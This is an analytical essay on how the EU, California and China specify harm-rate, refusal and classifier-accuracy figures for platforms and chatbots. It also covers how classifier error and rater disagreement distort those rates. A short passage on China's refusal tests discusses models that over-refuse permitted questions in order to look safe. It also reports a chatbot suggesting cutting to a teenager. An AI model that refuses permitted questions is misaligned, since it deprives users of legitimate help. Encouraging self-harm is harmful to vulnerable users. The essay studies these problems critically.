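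The rule on languages is more exact. If a German video with English subtitles breaks the rules, the company counts it under German when the violation is in the speech, under English when it is in the subtitles, and under both when it is in both. If the violation is only in the pictures, the company leaves the video out of the language figures.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies some freedom in choosing an indicator. The DSA applies to marketplaces, search engines and video platforms, and a program that recognises copies of known illegal images makes different mistakes from one that judges whether a comment is a threat. The European Commission also requires companies to justify their choice in a free-text column and describe how they calculated the indicator. Where possible, they should say how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. The instructions list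 eight measures that a company might discuss, including specificity and the miss rate.

Such explanations help someone who studies one company's report closely, but they don't make differently calculated numbers comparable, and comparability was one of the Commission's stated aims. A common definition of recall and a minimum random sample size would remove much of the ambiguity, although finding enough rare violations in a random sample can be expensive. The current rules also let a company leave part of the form empty if it gives a "specific and objective reason".

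### Accuracy and exposure are different quantities

Even perfectly calculated accuracy figures would not show how much illegal content users see. If two platforms both use a classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall, they report the same figures even if one receives 100 illegal posts per million and the other receives 10,000. The first would leave 10 illegal posts per million online, and the second would leave 1,000.

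The Commission asks about exposure in a different part of the forms, the field on moderation that companies undertake on their own initiative. There, companies must give "a measure of exposure to illegal or incompatible content". The Commission's example is the percentage of all content views that went to such content. Where applicable, companies must also estimate how many people such content reached before they acted on it. Of all the numbers the DSA forms require, the exposure measure is the closest to what a regulator would probably understand as a harm rate.

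This percentage is also one of the least specified measures. To calculate it, a company has to know which views were of illegal content, including content that its classifiers missed. The company could estimate this by having people label a random sample of views. The instructions also don't rule out counting only the views of content that the company later removed, in which case a platform that never removed anything would report zero exposure.

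The company answers in a text field of at most 5,000 characters, where it also has to describe its detection methods. The spreadsheet of numbers has no cell for exposure, so a researcher comparing companies can load thousands of removal counts automatically but has to read each report to find out how often users saw the content the companies were trying to remove.

### California counts crisis referrals

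The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may offer such a chatbot only if the operator maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. As part of the protocol, the operator must show a notification with details of a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

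From 1 July 2027, operators must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The only number in the report is how many of these referral notifications the operator issued in the preceding calendar year. The report must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from responding with suicidal content. The office posts data from the reports online. A separate clause requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation."

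The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) record includes every version of the bill, and the numbers it asked for changed considerably in eight months:

| Version | Numbers in the annual report | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Detections of suicidal ideation in minors; suicide attempts and deaths among those minors; times a chatbot raised the subject | Yes |
| 24 March | Detections in minors; times a chatbot raised the subject | Yes |
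| 28 March to July | Detections in all users; times a chatbot raised the subject | Yes |
| 4 September, later enacted | Crisis referrals issued | No |

The January version came closest to measuring what happened to people, although an operator often could not know that a user had attempted suicide. The versions from March to July covered conversations instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described the two remaining counts as a record of how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised it.

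The purpose of collecting the data was vague from the start. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) pointed out that the bill did not specify what the department receiving the reports should do with them. Later that month an amendment directed the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and required the office to publish the data, but still did not specify how to interpret a high or low number.

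The clearest statement of purpose came from a supporter, the California State Association of Psychiatrists, which wrote that the data would help policymakers and mental health professionals understand how chatbots might affect young people's mental health. Its letter praised a requirement to report suicidal ideation detected among minors. The Senate's final analysis quoted the letter in September, but by then the bill no longer contained that requirement.

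### What the swap changed

Counting operators' referrals instead of users' suicidal ideation made the number easier to produce, because software can log each notification it displays. The new count is probably more reliable in the measurement-theory sense, since two people who examined the same log should get the same total. It is harder to argue that it is a more valid measure of chatbots' effect on mental health.

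A better classifier, for instance, raises the number of referrals an operator reports. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 2,000 conversations every year. An operator's classifier finds half of them and raises 500 false alarms, so the operator reports 1,500 referrals. The next year it installs a classifier that finds 90% of them with the same number of false alarms, and it reports 2,300. The count has risen by more than half, although users are in no more distress and the number of conversations in which someone needed a referral and got none has fallen from 1,000 to 200. Anyone who treats the count as a harm rate would conclude that the service had become more dangerous.

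The count is not much more reliable as a measure of effort. An operator can raise it by showing the hotline to everyone who mentions feeling sad, or by repeating the notification after each message in a conversation. Under the law, the count is the number of notifications the operator issued, so one user could account for one referral or ten. If the total falls, users may be doing better, or the classifier may be missing more users in distress.

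The earlier count of detected ideation would have had much of this problem, since it too depended on the detector. The enacted law has no replacement for the count of times a chatbot itself brought up suicide or suicidal actions. That was the only count of the chatbot's own conduct, which was a large part of the reason for the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a news report about a 17-year-old in Texas to whom a chatbot had suggested cutting as a way to cope with sadness. An operator must describe its protocol for preventing suicidal content, but its report will not include the number of times the protocol failed.

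That count would have needed careful definition too. Crisis counsellors often ask people directly whether they are thinking of suicide. If a chatbot had asked a distressed user the same question, that might have added to its operator's total, just as encouraging self-harm would have. The Legislature could have told operators to count the two separately, but it dropped the number instead, which left the public with no figure for either.

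The September amendments also postponed the first reports to July 2027 and, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amended *SB 243* (2025), replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The analysis reprints a letter in which the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the bill could give parents a false sense of protection. The group objected to weaker notifications, new exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay, but not to the change in what operators had to count.

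TechNet and other trade organisations opposed the reporting requirements, according to the California Legislature's July analysis of *SB 243* (2025). They argued that annual reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI models without reducing risk much. They also said the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad, because it wasn't clear when a model "meets a user's social needs". The final text exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some smart speakers. It is still open to dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot has to report if people also use it for company.

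### What "evidence-based" leaves open

SB 243 doesn't define "evidence-based methods". It doesn't specify a test, a minimum recall or who should judge the evidence. An operator might base its classifier on a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess suicide risk. But evidence that the questionnaire works when a clinician asks a patient the questions would not show that software can apply the same categories to chat messages. The new use would need its own evidence, as Messick and Kane argued about tests in general.

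The clause also only partly matches the number in the report. It concerns the measurement of suicidal ideation, but operators must issue referrals for self-harm as well. A user who writes about cutting without any wish to die should receive a notification, even though a perfect measure of suicidal ideation would exclude them. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation but not to report the result.

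Readers won't be able to turn the count into a rate either, because the law limits reports to the listed information, which does not include the number of users or conversations. According to the Legislature's analyses, Character.ai has more than 20 million users. Ten thousand referrals would be fewer than one per 2,000 users on a service of that size, but one per five users on an app with 50,000. An operator could describe its classifier's accuracy as part of its detection protocol, but the law doesn't require it to.

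The law also does not set up any routine check of the numbers. The state expects the Office of Suicide Prevention to collect and publish the data with its existing staff. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, but people will rarely be able to prove that an inaccurate total in an annual report injured them.

### Further state measures in 2026

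Later proposals in California could change what the count means before operators file their first reports. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reviewed AB 1988, a bill that would require companion-chatbot operators to adopt policies for detecting "credible crisis expressions". Because of the word "credible", operators would have to judge how serious an expression is. A classifier built for that purpose should ignore jokes and song lyrics that a simpler one might flag. If an operator also used this classifier to trigger referrals, the total it reports would probably drop, partly because it would refer fewer people by mistake.

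Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of laws in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. If young people spend less time with chatbots as a result, they may have fewer conversations in which a referral could occur. The total number of referrals could fall for that reason alone, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had without a count of conversations.

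### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in defining safety numerically. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It aims to set a safety baseline and support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation dated May 2026. CSET cautions that it's unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

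The main number is a "qualified rate", the share of a model's sampled outputs that contain none of 31 listed risks. It must be at least 90%. An appendix, which the standard marks as being for reference, explains how to test this and adds pass marks for refusals:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | People |
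| Outputs free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | Keywords, classification models or similar tools |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | People |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | People |

The company draws these questions at random from larger banks, which it should update at least monthly. The bank for the qualified rate needs at least 2,000 questions, and each of the two refusal banks needs at least 500. These instructions are much more specific than the EU's because they set a minimum sample and a pass mark, and they don't allow a classifier to be the only judge.

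The result can depend on whether people or a classifier check the answers, because the appendix requires classification models to cover all 31 risks but sets no minimum accuracy for them. Suppose 180 of 1,000 answers contain a listed risk. A classifier that found half of them and raised no false alarms would flag 90 answers, and the model being tested would pass with 91%. Human reviewers who found all 180 would give the same model 82%, and it would fail.

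For training data, the standard sets different thresholds for manual and automated checks. At least 96% of a sample checked by people must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information, compared with at least 98% of a sample checked with technical tools. The standard does not explain the difference, but a higher threshold for software would make sense if keywords and classifiers miss some material that people notice. The same tools may also have been used to filter the data earlier, in which case they would find little on a second pass.

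The questions deliberately cover the listed risks, so the qualified rate, like the results of OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, does not estimate harm in live use. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so the test does not measure the effect of filters that might stop a bad answer from reaching a user.

The list of risks is also broad. It includes incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, gender discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and, for certain sensitive services, answers that can't help the user. The qualified rate gives each of these the same weight. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 50 questions makes up 2.5% of the total. A model could fail every question on three such risks, including terrorism, and still be likely to pass if it did well on the rest.

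A model near the pass mark can also pass or fail by chance. If its true qualified rate were 89%, it would reach 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six. The standard sets no margin of error around the pass mark.

Its rules on refusals address a problem that the other regimes mostly ignore. A model that refused every question would produce almost no prohibited content and might look very safe. It would fail the second refusal test, which lets a model refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and about gender, age and health. In the previous section's terms, the test provides some consequential evidence, since it shows whether a company achieved a low rate of harmful output by making its model useless on sensitive subjects. It can't show whether the line between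 acceptable and forbidden answers is in the right place, because the company writes the questions within categories that the state has chosen.

### A code that mentions validity

None of these three regimes requires companies to show that their numbers are valid measures. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, comes closer. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of the most advanced models, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it doesn't come from a flaw in the method, and external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The code applies these requirements to evaluations of severe, large-scale risks, so they don't cover the accuracy figures that platforms report under the DSA.

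### What each number appears to measure

The duties seem meant to measure four constructs. Exposure is how much harmful content reaches users. Illegality is how much content breaks the law or official rules. Diligence is how well a company looks for harm and responds to it. Over-removal is how much acceptable content a company blocks, including questions its chatbot should answer but refuses.

| Duty | Number | Apparent construct | Main thing left undefined |
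|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, accuracy indicators | Precision | Over-removal | Whether the law or the company's terms decide that a removal was wrong |
| DSA, accuracy indicators | Recall | Diligence | How to find the content that the system missed |
| DSA, accuracy indicators | Accuracy | Diligence or over-removal, depending on the formula | The formula and the sample |
| DSA, own-initiative moderation | Removals of illegal content, by category | Illegality | How much illegal content the company did not find |
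| DSA, own-initiative moderation | Share of views, or another measure of exposure | Exposure | Whether to estimate the views of undetected content |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals issued | Diligence | "Evidence-based methods", and how often to repeat a notification |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 90% of outputs free of 31 risks | Illegality | The accuracy of the classification models |
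| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 95% refusal of forbidden questions | Diligence | How hard the questions should be |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | At most 5% refusal of permitted questions | Over-removal | How close the questions should come to forbidden subjects |

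## From a legal category to a classifier's label

A classifier can't apply a legal term such as "suicidal ideation" until someone turns it into instructions or labelled examples. Lawmakers choose the term, and a company writes a policy to cover it. The company's labelling guide then breaks the policy into questions about individual messages. People label thousands of messages using the guide, and engineers either train a classifier on the labels or use them to check a language model prompted with the policy. The category can become narrower or broader at every step, and the harm rate counts the messages that fit the final version.

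### Six messages and one legal term

Nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content and to direct users to crisis services, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. The laws don't define "suicidal ideation", which clinicians use for anything from a passing wish not to wake up to a plan with a date.

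Imagine a company whose policy is to flag any message in which a user expresses a wish or plan to die or to injure themselves, or describes disordered eating. Under its labelling guide, people judge each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. Three people label each message and the majority decides. Six messages might then fare as follows, where "yes" means that the message counts:

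| User's message | Law, on a plausible reading | Policy | Guide | Majority label | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill myself tonight." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| "I haven't eaten since Sunday and I'm proud of it." | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm still going to do what I told you yesterday." (The user had described a suicide plan.) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
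| "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "This homework makes me want to die." | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The second message comes from a real test in which, Hanson reports, a chatbot took it for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The imaginary company's policy excludes the message because the user states no wish to die. The policy also covers disordered eating, which the states' list doesn't mention. Some real classifiers cover it too. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) lists disordered eating under "Suicide & Self-Harm" in a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier.

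The fourth message isn't counted because the labellers can't see what the user wrote the day before. Two of the three labellers mistake the fifth for ordinary exhaustion. Only the last error comes from the classifier alone. It flags the homework message because the wording resembles that of real cases.

The classifier does well when the company checks it against its own human labels. It finds both messages the labellers marked and raises one false alarm, on the homework message. But it finds only one of the four messages that probably count under the law. Improving the classifier would fix the false alarm but not the three misses, which come from the policy, the guide and the labellers.

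A language model prompted with the policy might classify the message about not waking up correctly, since it doesn't learn from the labellers' majority, but it can't account for anything the policy left out.

### When company terms take the place of the law

Large social media platforms often drop the legal category at the policy step. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that eight platforms filed on the EU's new forms, covering the second half of 2025. Together, the platforms reported taking about 794 million moderation actions on their own initiative because content broke their terms of service. Most of the platforms reported taking no actions on their own initiative because content was illegal. Facebook and Instagram were the main exceptions.

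The platforms gave different explanations. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they file content under their terms when it breaks both the terms and the law. Snapchat and TikTok said they use their terms as the basis for every action they take on their own initiative, although TikTok also sent the EU's public database more than a hundred records of own-initiative actions against illegal content. X said it does not use illegality as a basis for measures it takes on its own initiative.

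Platforms have a practical reason to judge posts against their own terms rather than the law. The terms apply in every country and usually forbid more than the law does, while deciding that a post is illegal requires someone to apply a particular country's law to it. If the terms already justify removal, answering the legal question costs money and doesn't change what happens to the post.

Published removal figures depend on the platform's own rules, which can differ from the law. A platform that extends its hate-speech rule to insults about people's education will report more hate-speech removals, even if users post no more illegal hate speech than before. And if a country outlaws something the platform already banned, the figures won't change.

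Snapchat was the only platform that systematically used a database field to mark which actions under its terms also involved illegal content. It did so in 28.9% of cases, so the overlap between terms violations and illegal content can be large. However, Snapchat's database records cover only about 0.7 million of the nearly 20 million own-initiative actions in its report, and the share may differ in the rest. Outsiders can't estimate the overlap for the other platforms.

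### Categories that don't line up

A company that buys a classifier usually gets a taxonomy with it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes three open classifiers with quite different taxonomies. Llama Guard 3 uses the hazard taxonomy that MLCommons developed for its AILuminate benchmark. Google's ShieldGemma has four categories, and WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, has four different ones. OpenAI's moderation service for developers has six broad categories. The table lists these taxonomies alongside the three terms in the US state laws.

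| Term in the state laws | Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate | OpenAI moderation service | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | "Suicide & Self-Harm" | "Self-harm" | No category of its own; "dangerous content" is the nearest | No category of its own |
| Self-harm | "Suicide & Self-Harm" | "Self-harm" | As above | No category of its own |
| Suicidal ideation | No category of its own | No broad category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |
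| *Labels outside the states' list* | Specialised advice, defamation, privacy, hate and others | Harassment, hate, illicit activity, sexual content, violence | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content | Privacy, misinformation, harmful language, malicious uses |

Suicidal ideation doesn't match the classifiers' labels well because it is a person's experience, while the classifiers sort text by subject or by how harmful it is. A "self-harm" category can include a message from a user in crisis, a chatbot answer that encourages cutting, and a request for a dangerous scene in a novel. An operator who counted all of these would not be reporting the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts.

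The gaps are different for other legal lists. China's 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, but none of these four classifiers has a category for it. A company using one of them for the Chinese test would have to add its own rules for that risk.

Categories from different datasets can't be reliably matched by name. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes combining nine safety datasets under 15 shared categories. The researchers found that carrying over the old labels introduced mismatches and noise, so they relabelled everything with three language models and had human experts review the cases where the models disagreed. They also merged "hate speech" with "discrimination" because the two often occurred together. Merging them is sensible for training a classifier, but a regulator whose law treats them as separate offences couldn't tell them apart from the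 merged label.

### The same text, different rates

An extra category can account for most of a classifier's harm rate. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running three tools on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of them, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "specialised advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice, so it includes much of what therapists normally do. Without those flags, Llama Guard's rate would have been about 3%, close to the rates of the other two tools.

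Two members of the team had also labelled the transcripts themselves, using OpenAI's categories. OpenAI's service flagged only 9% of what they labelled harmful, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Balanced accuracy, the average of this percentage (recall) and specificity, was between 51% and 53% for all three tools, while random guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma had produced similar low harm rates, but both missed over 90% of what the researchers considered harmful. The team also tried giving each tool another tool's definitions, but this produced no reliable results, partly because classifiers like OpenAI's moderation service have fixed categories.

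Tools disagree on a single category too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested how five commercial services detect hate speech, with more than five million queries in 2024. They balanced their four datasets so that half the items were hateful, which means that a perfect service would have flagged 50%. The error rates they published imply these flagged shares for three of the services on two of the datasets:

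| Service | ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate, partly machine-written) | Civil Comments (longer comments by people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13% | 41% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 28% | 50% |
| Google Natural Language | 52% | 78% |

On ToxiGen, Google's service came closest to the true rate of 50%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out: it wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless items and missed 36% of the hateful ones. Amazon's service was by far the most accurate of the three there, but its rate was much too low. No fixed conversion between vendors' rates would work, because Google's rate was four times Perspective's on the first dataset and less than twice Perspective's on the second.

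Errors also varied with the group the text was about. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words such as "black" as a sign of hate. They flagged too much harmless speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed a lot of coded hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. If more people on a platform started to discuss their own identity, a classifier with this fault would report more hate speech. The vendors may have improved their services since 2024. Part of the disagreement may also come from the study itself, since the researchers had to choose the categories from each vendor that best matched each dataset's definition of hate.

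Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, controlled the wording more tightly by building over 1.3 million English sentences from templates and changing only parts of them, including which of 125 groups each sentence was about. For hateful sentences about Christians, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.97 and Perspective gave 0.59. Scores from different tools don't share a scale, so this gap doesn't directly translate into a difference in the share of sentences each tool would flag.

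Their sentences that combine praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people", are more revealing. When the slur was one against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.0, and OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Whether a slur alone makes a sentence hate speech depends on the definition, and each vendor had in effect chosen one for its customers. The tools also disagreed more about groups based on education or interests, which hate-speech laws seldom protect, than about groups based on race or sexual orientation. Fasching and Lelkes expect that the disparities could be larger in languages other than English. Their school, Annenberg at the University of Pennsylvania, says they are extending the research to compare the tools with people's perceptions of hate speech and with US legal definitions of unprotected speech.

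Sometimes a tool has no label for the distinction that people want to make. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), people separated reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, from derogatory ones. Overall agreement between the tools and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers point out that the tools' scores and the human labels don't measure the same thing. OpenAI's service, for example, scores harassment and hate, and a tool can score those accurately but be useless for telling the two uses of a slur apart.

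Models can agree much more closely when they apply the same policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two general-purpose models, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the same examples of how the social network Bluesky applies its rules. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, their agreement was 0.82 on a scale similar to kappa. Llama Guard benefited less. On one set of posts, it flagged 11.5% under its own policy and 7.5% under Bluesky's, and its precision rose only from 9% to 16%.

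*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) also used Bluesky posts and found that language models matched Bluesky's own "rude" labels 84% to 91% of the time, about as often as human moderators agreed with each other (83% to 92%). These percentages include agreement by chance, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between vendors comes from their definitions, and that a regulator could reduce it by prescribing a single definition.

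### When doctors disagree about the right label

A common definition helps only if people can apply it consistently. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. A language model scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10. To check these scores, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges on the same scale, and 104 of them were rated by at least two doctors.

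The doctors agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31. This means, roughly, that 31% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the exchanges, and the rest came from differences between the doctors and from noise. After the researchers adjusted for how harsh each doctor was overall, two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge's ratings correlated with a single doctor's at 0.49. The researchers concluded that the automated ratings were "at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment."

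On this reading the classifier is good enough, and other results in the study support that conclusion. Scores from judges built on two companies' models correlated at 0.91, and rewording the scoring instructions barely changed the results. The judge's scores also agreed well (ICC 0.73) with those of a psychiatrist who rated whole conversations, although he co-wrote the study and helped choose what the judge should look for.

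But matching a second doctor is a weak test when doctors agree so little. Suppose that each doctor's rating is a shared clinical judgement plus random noise. Noise in both ratings then lowers the correlation between two doctors to 0.41. A judge that reproduced the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with a single doctor at the square root of 0.41, or about 0.64. The actual judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 with the shared judgement (0.49 divided by 0.64), respectable but well short of perfect.

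The calculation also assumes that the doctors differ only by chance, but psychiatrists might have agreed more. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Six were family doctors or general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using the same rubric, and found little agreement. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, the subject of the state laws, and smallest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

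Interviews suggested that raters disagreed because some put safety first, some put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and some stressed the person's culture. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might consider an immediate hotline referral good practice, while a colleague might worry that it would end the conversation with someone who had just begun to open up. If one scores a response 5 and the other scores it 1, the average of 3 reflects neither view. Adding raters would make the average more stable but wouldn't make it a better measure of harm.

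This supports a different reading of the audit, which is that nobody has yet defined the construct well enough to measure it. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are across the profession, but their disagreement shows that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee consensus.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues got much better results with a more detailed procedure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. After training and calibration, six mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on a 30-item form. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.77, and a language model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Instead of giving broad impressions, the clinicians answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked the user directly about suicidal thoughts or safety.

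The six clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, even though they all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose researchers ran the study. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm" for the same behaviour. Clinicians from elsewhere might apply the form less consistently.

A detailed rating form makes agreement easier because it defines harm in advance. Under this form, a chatbot gets the worst rating if it fails to check a user's safety when there are signs of risk. More than half of the clinicians' ratings on that point were "high potential for harm" because of this failure. A psychiatrist who thinks a chatbot can ask directly about safety too early could follow the form perfectly and still reject the resulting harm rate.

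Automated judges are probably good enough to rank chatbots or to find conversations that a clinician should read, because they are consistent and capture much of what clinicians agree on. Measuring an absolute rate also requires deciding which clinical view should count. Suppose three clinicians review 1,000 responses. All three consider 12 harmful, at least two consider 30 harmful, and at least one considers 70 harmful. The company could report 1.2%, 3% or 7%, and a classifier trained to match any of the three could be accurate. A regulator who saw all three figures would know how much the rate depended on which view was counted.

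### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

This disagreement also affects the laws that require "evidence-based" methods. Hanson argues that companies can't tell what regulators will accept. He mentions no scalable method that reliably predicts suicide attempts outside clinical settings, and he doubts that any single approach can capture the different ways people express suicidal thoughts.

Prediction may be the wrong test, however. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which even clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so hardly any operator could comply if "evidence-based" meant being able to predict suicide attempts. California's duty to refer a user begins when the user expresses suicidal ideation, and researchers can test how well software recognises such expressions.

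That is a more realistic standard, though it still depends on what people can infer from text. Bentley and colleagues assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the same level 71.6% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they chose a lower one. The language models playing the users may have portrayed the risk badly, or the clinicians may have underestimated it. Either way, a classifier trained on the clinicians' labels would learn to assign lower risk levels than the researchers intended.

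Other states' laws raise similar problems with different wording. According to Hanson, Connecticut will require operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when they respond to such users, without specifying which psychiatrist's idea of best practice applies. Oregon's law extends detection to self-harm "intent", so an operator may have to infer something the user hasn't said.

A regulator could settle much of this by publishing examples of messages that must trigger a referral and messages that need not, including jokes, remarks that make sense only in context, and passive statements like the one about wondering about death. It could then require companies to report recall separately for each type. A detector that found 95% of explicit statements but only 20% of passive ones would no longer be accepted as "evidence-based" based on the first figure alone.

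## Classifier errors, thresholds and calibration

Even if a regulator settled the definition of suicidal ideation, published examples and required every company to use them, the classifiers would still make mistakes. When a harm is rare, those mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases. How far they distort the reported rate depends on the prevalence of the harm and on the classifier's recall (the share of harmful items it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless items it does not flag).

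### How errors add up to a rate

Every flag is either correct or a false alarm. Correct flags, as a share of all items, equal recall times prevalence. Harmless items make up the rest of the total, 1 − prevalence, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 − specificity of them. Adding the two gives:

**flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 0.15% of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995.

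| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |

The company reports a harm rate of 0.63%, more than four times the true rate, and only 21% of the flags are right.

If harm on the service doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 0.77%. If harm stopped, the company would still report 0.50%. If harm stayed the same but the classifier began to flag 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the company would report 1.13%. When a harm is rare, the reported rate mostly reflects the false-positive rate, so the chatbot company that told its regulator that 0.5% of its responses were harmful may have had no harmful responses.

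Some classifiers have a specificity well above 0.995 on ordinary traffic. When OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 in live use, its grader flagged only 4.6 turns per 100,000 for extremism, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.005% of harmless turns. But that figure doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

Classifier errors can also lower a measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out where the bias changes direction. In the terms used here, a classifier overstates prevalence when the true value is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − recall − specificity) and understates it above that point. In the example, that point is 4.8%, so the same classifier would overstate the prevalence of a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations and slightly understate the prevalence of one that occurs in 10%.

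### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the recall and specificity can rearrange the formula to find the prevalence:

**prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978. In the example, it gives the true rate of 0.15% (0.00134 ÷ 0.895).

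In practice the company has to estimate its classifier's specificity, and a tiny error in the estimate ruins the answer:

| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.993 | −0.07% |
| 0.994 | 0.04% |
| 0.995 (correct) | 0.15% |
| 0.996 | 0.26% |

Recall matters far less. A company that believed its recall was 0.80 instead of 0.90 would get 0.17%.

People would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to estimate a specificity of 0.995 to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. Evaluators often have far fewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

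Correcting a rate for classifier error can give a negative result, which some researchers replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper are similar. GPT-5.4 had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected share became zero. This convention is reasonable in a research paper that explains it, but in a compliance report the zero would look like proof that no harm occurred.

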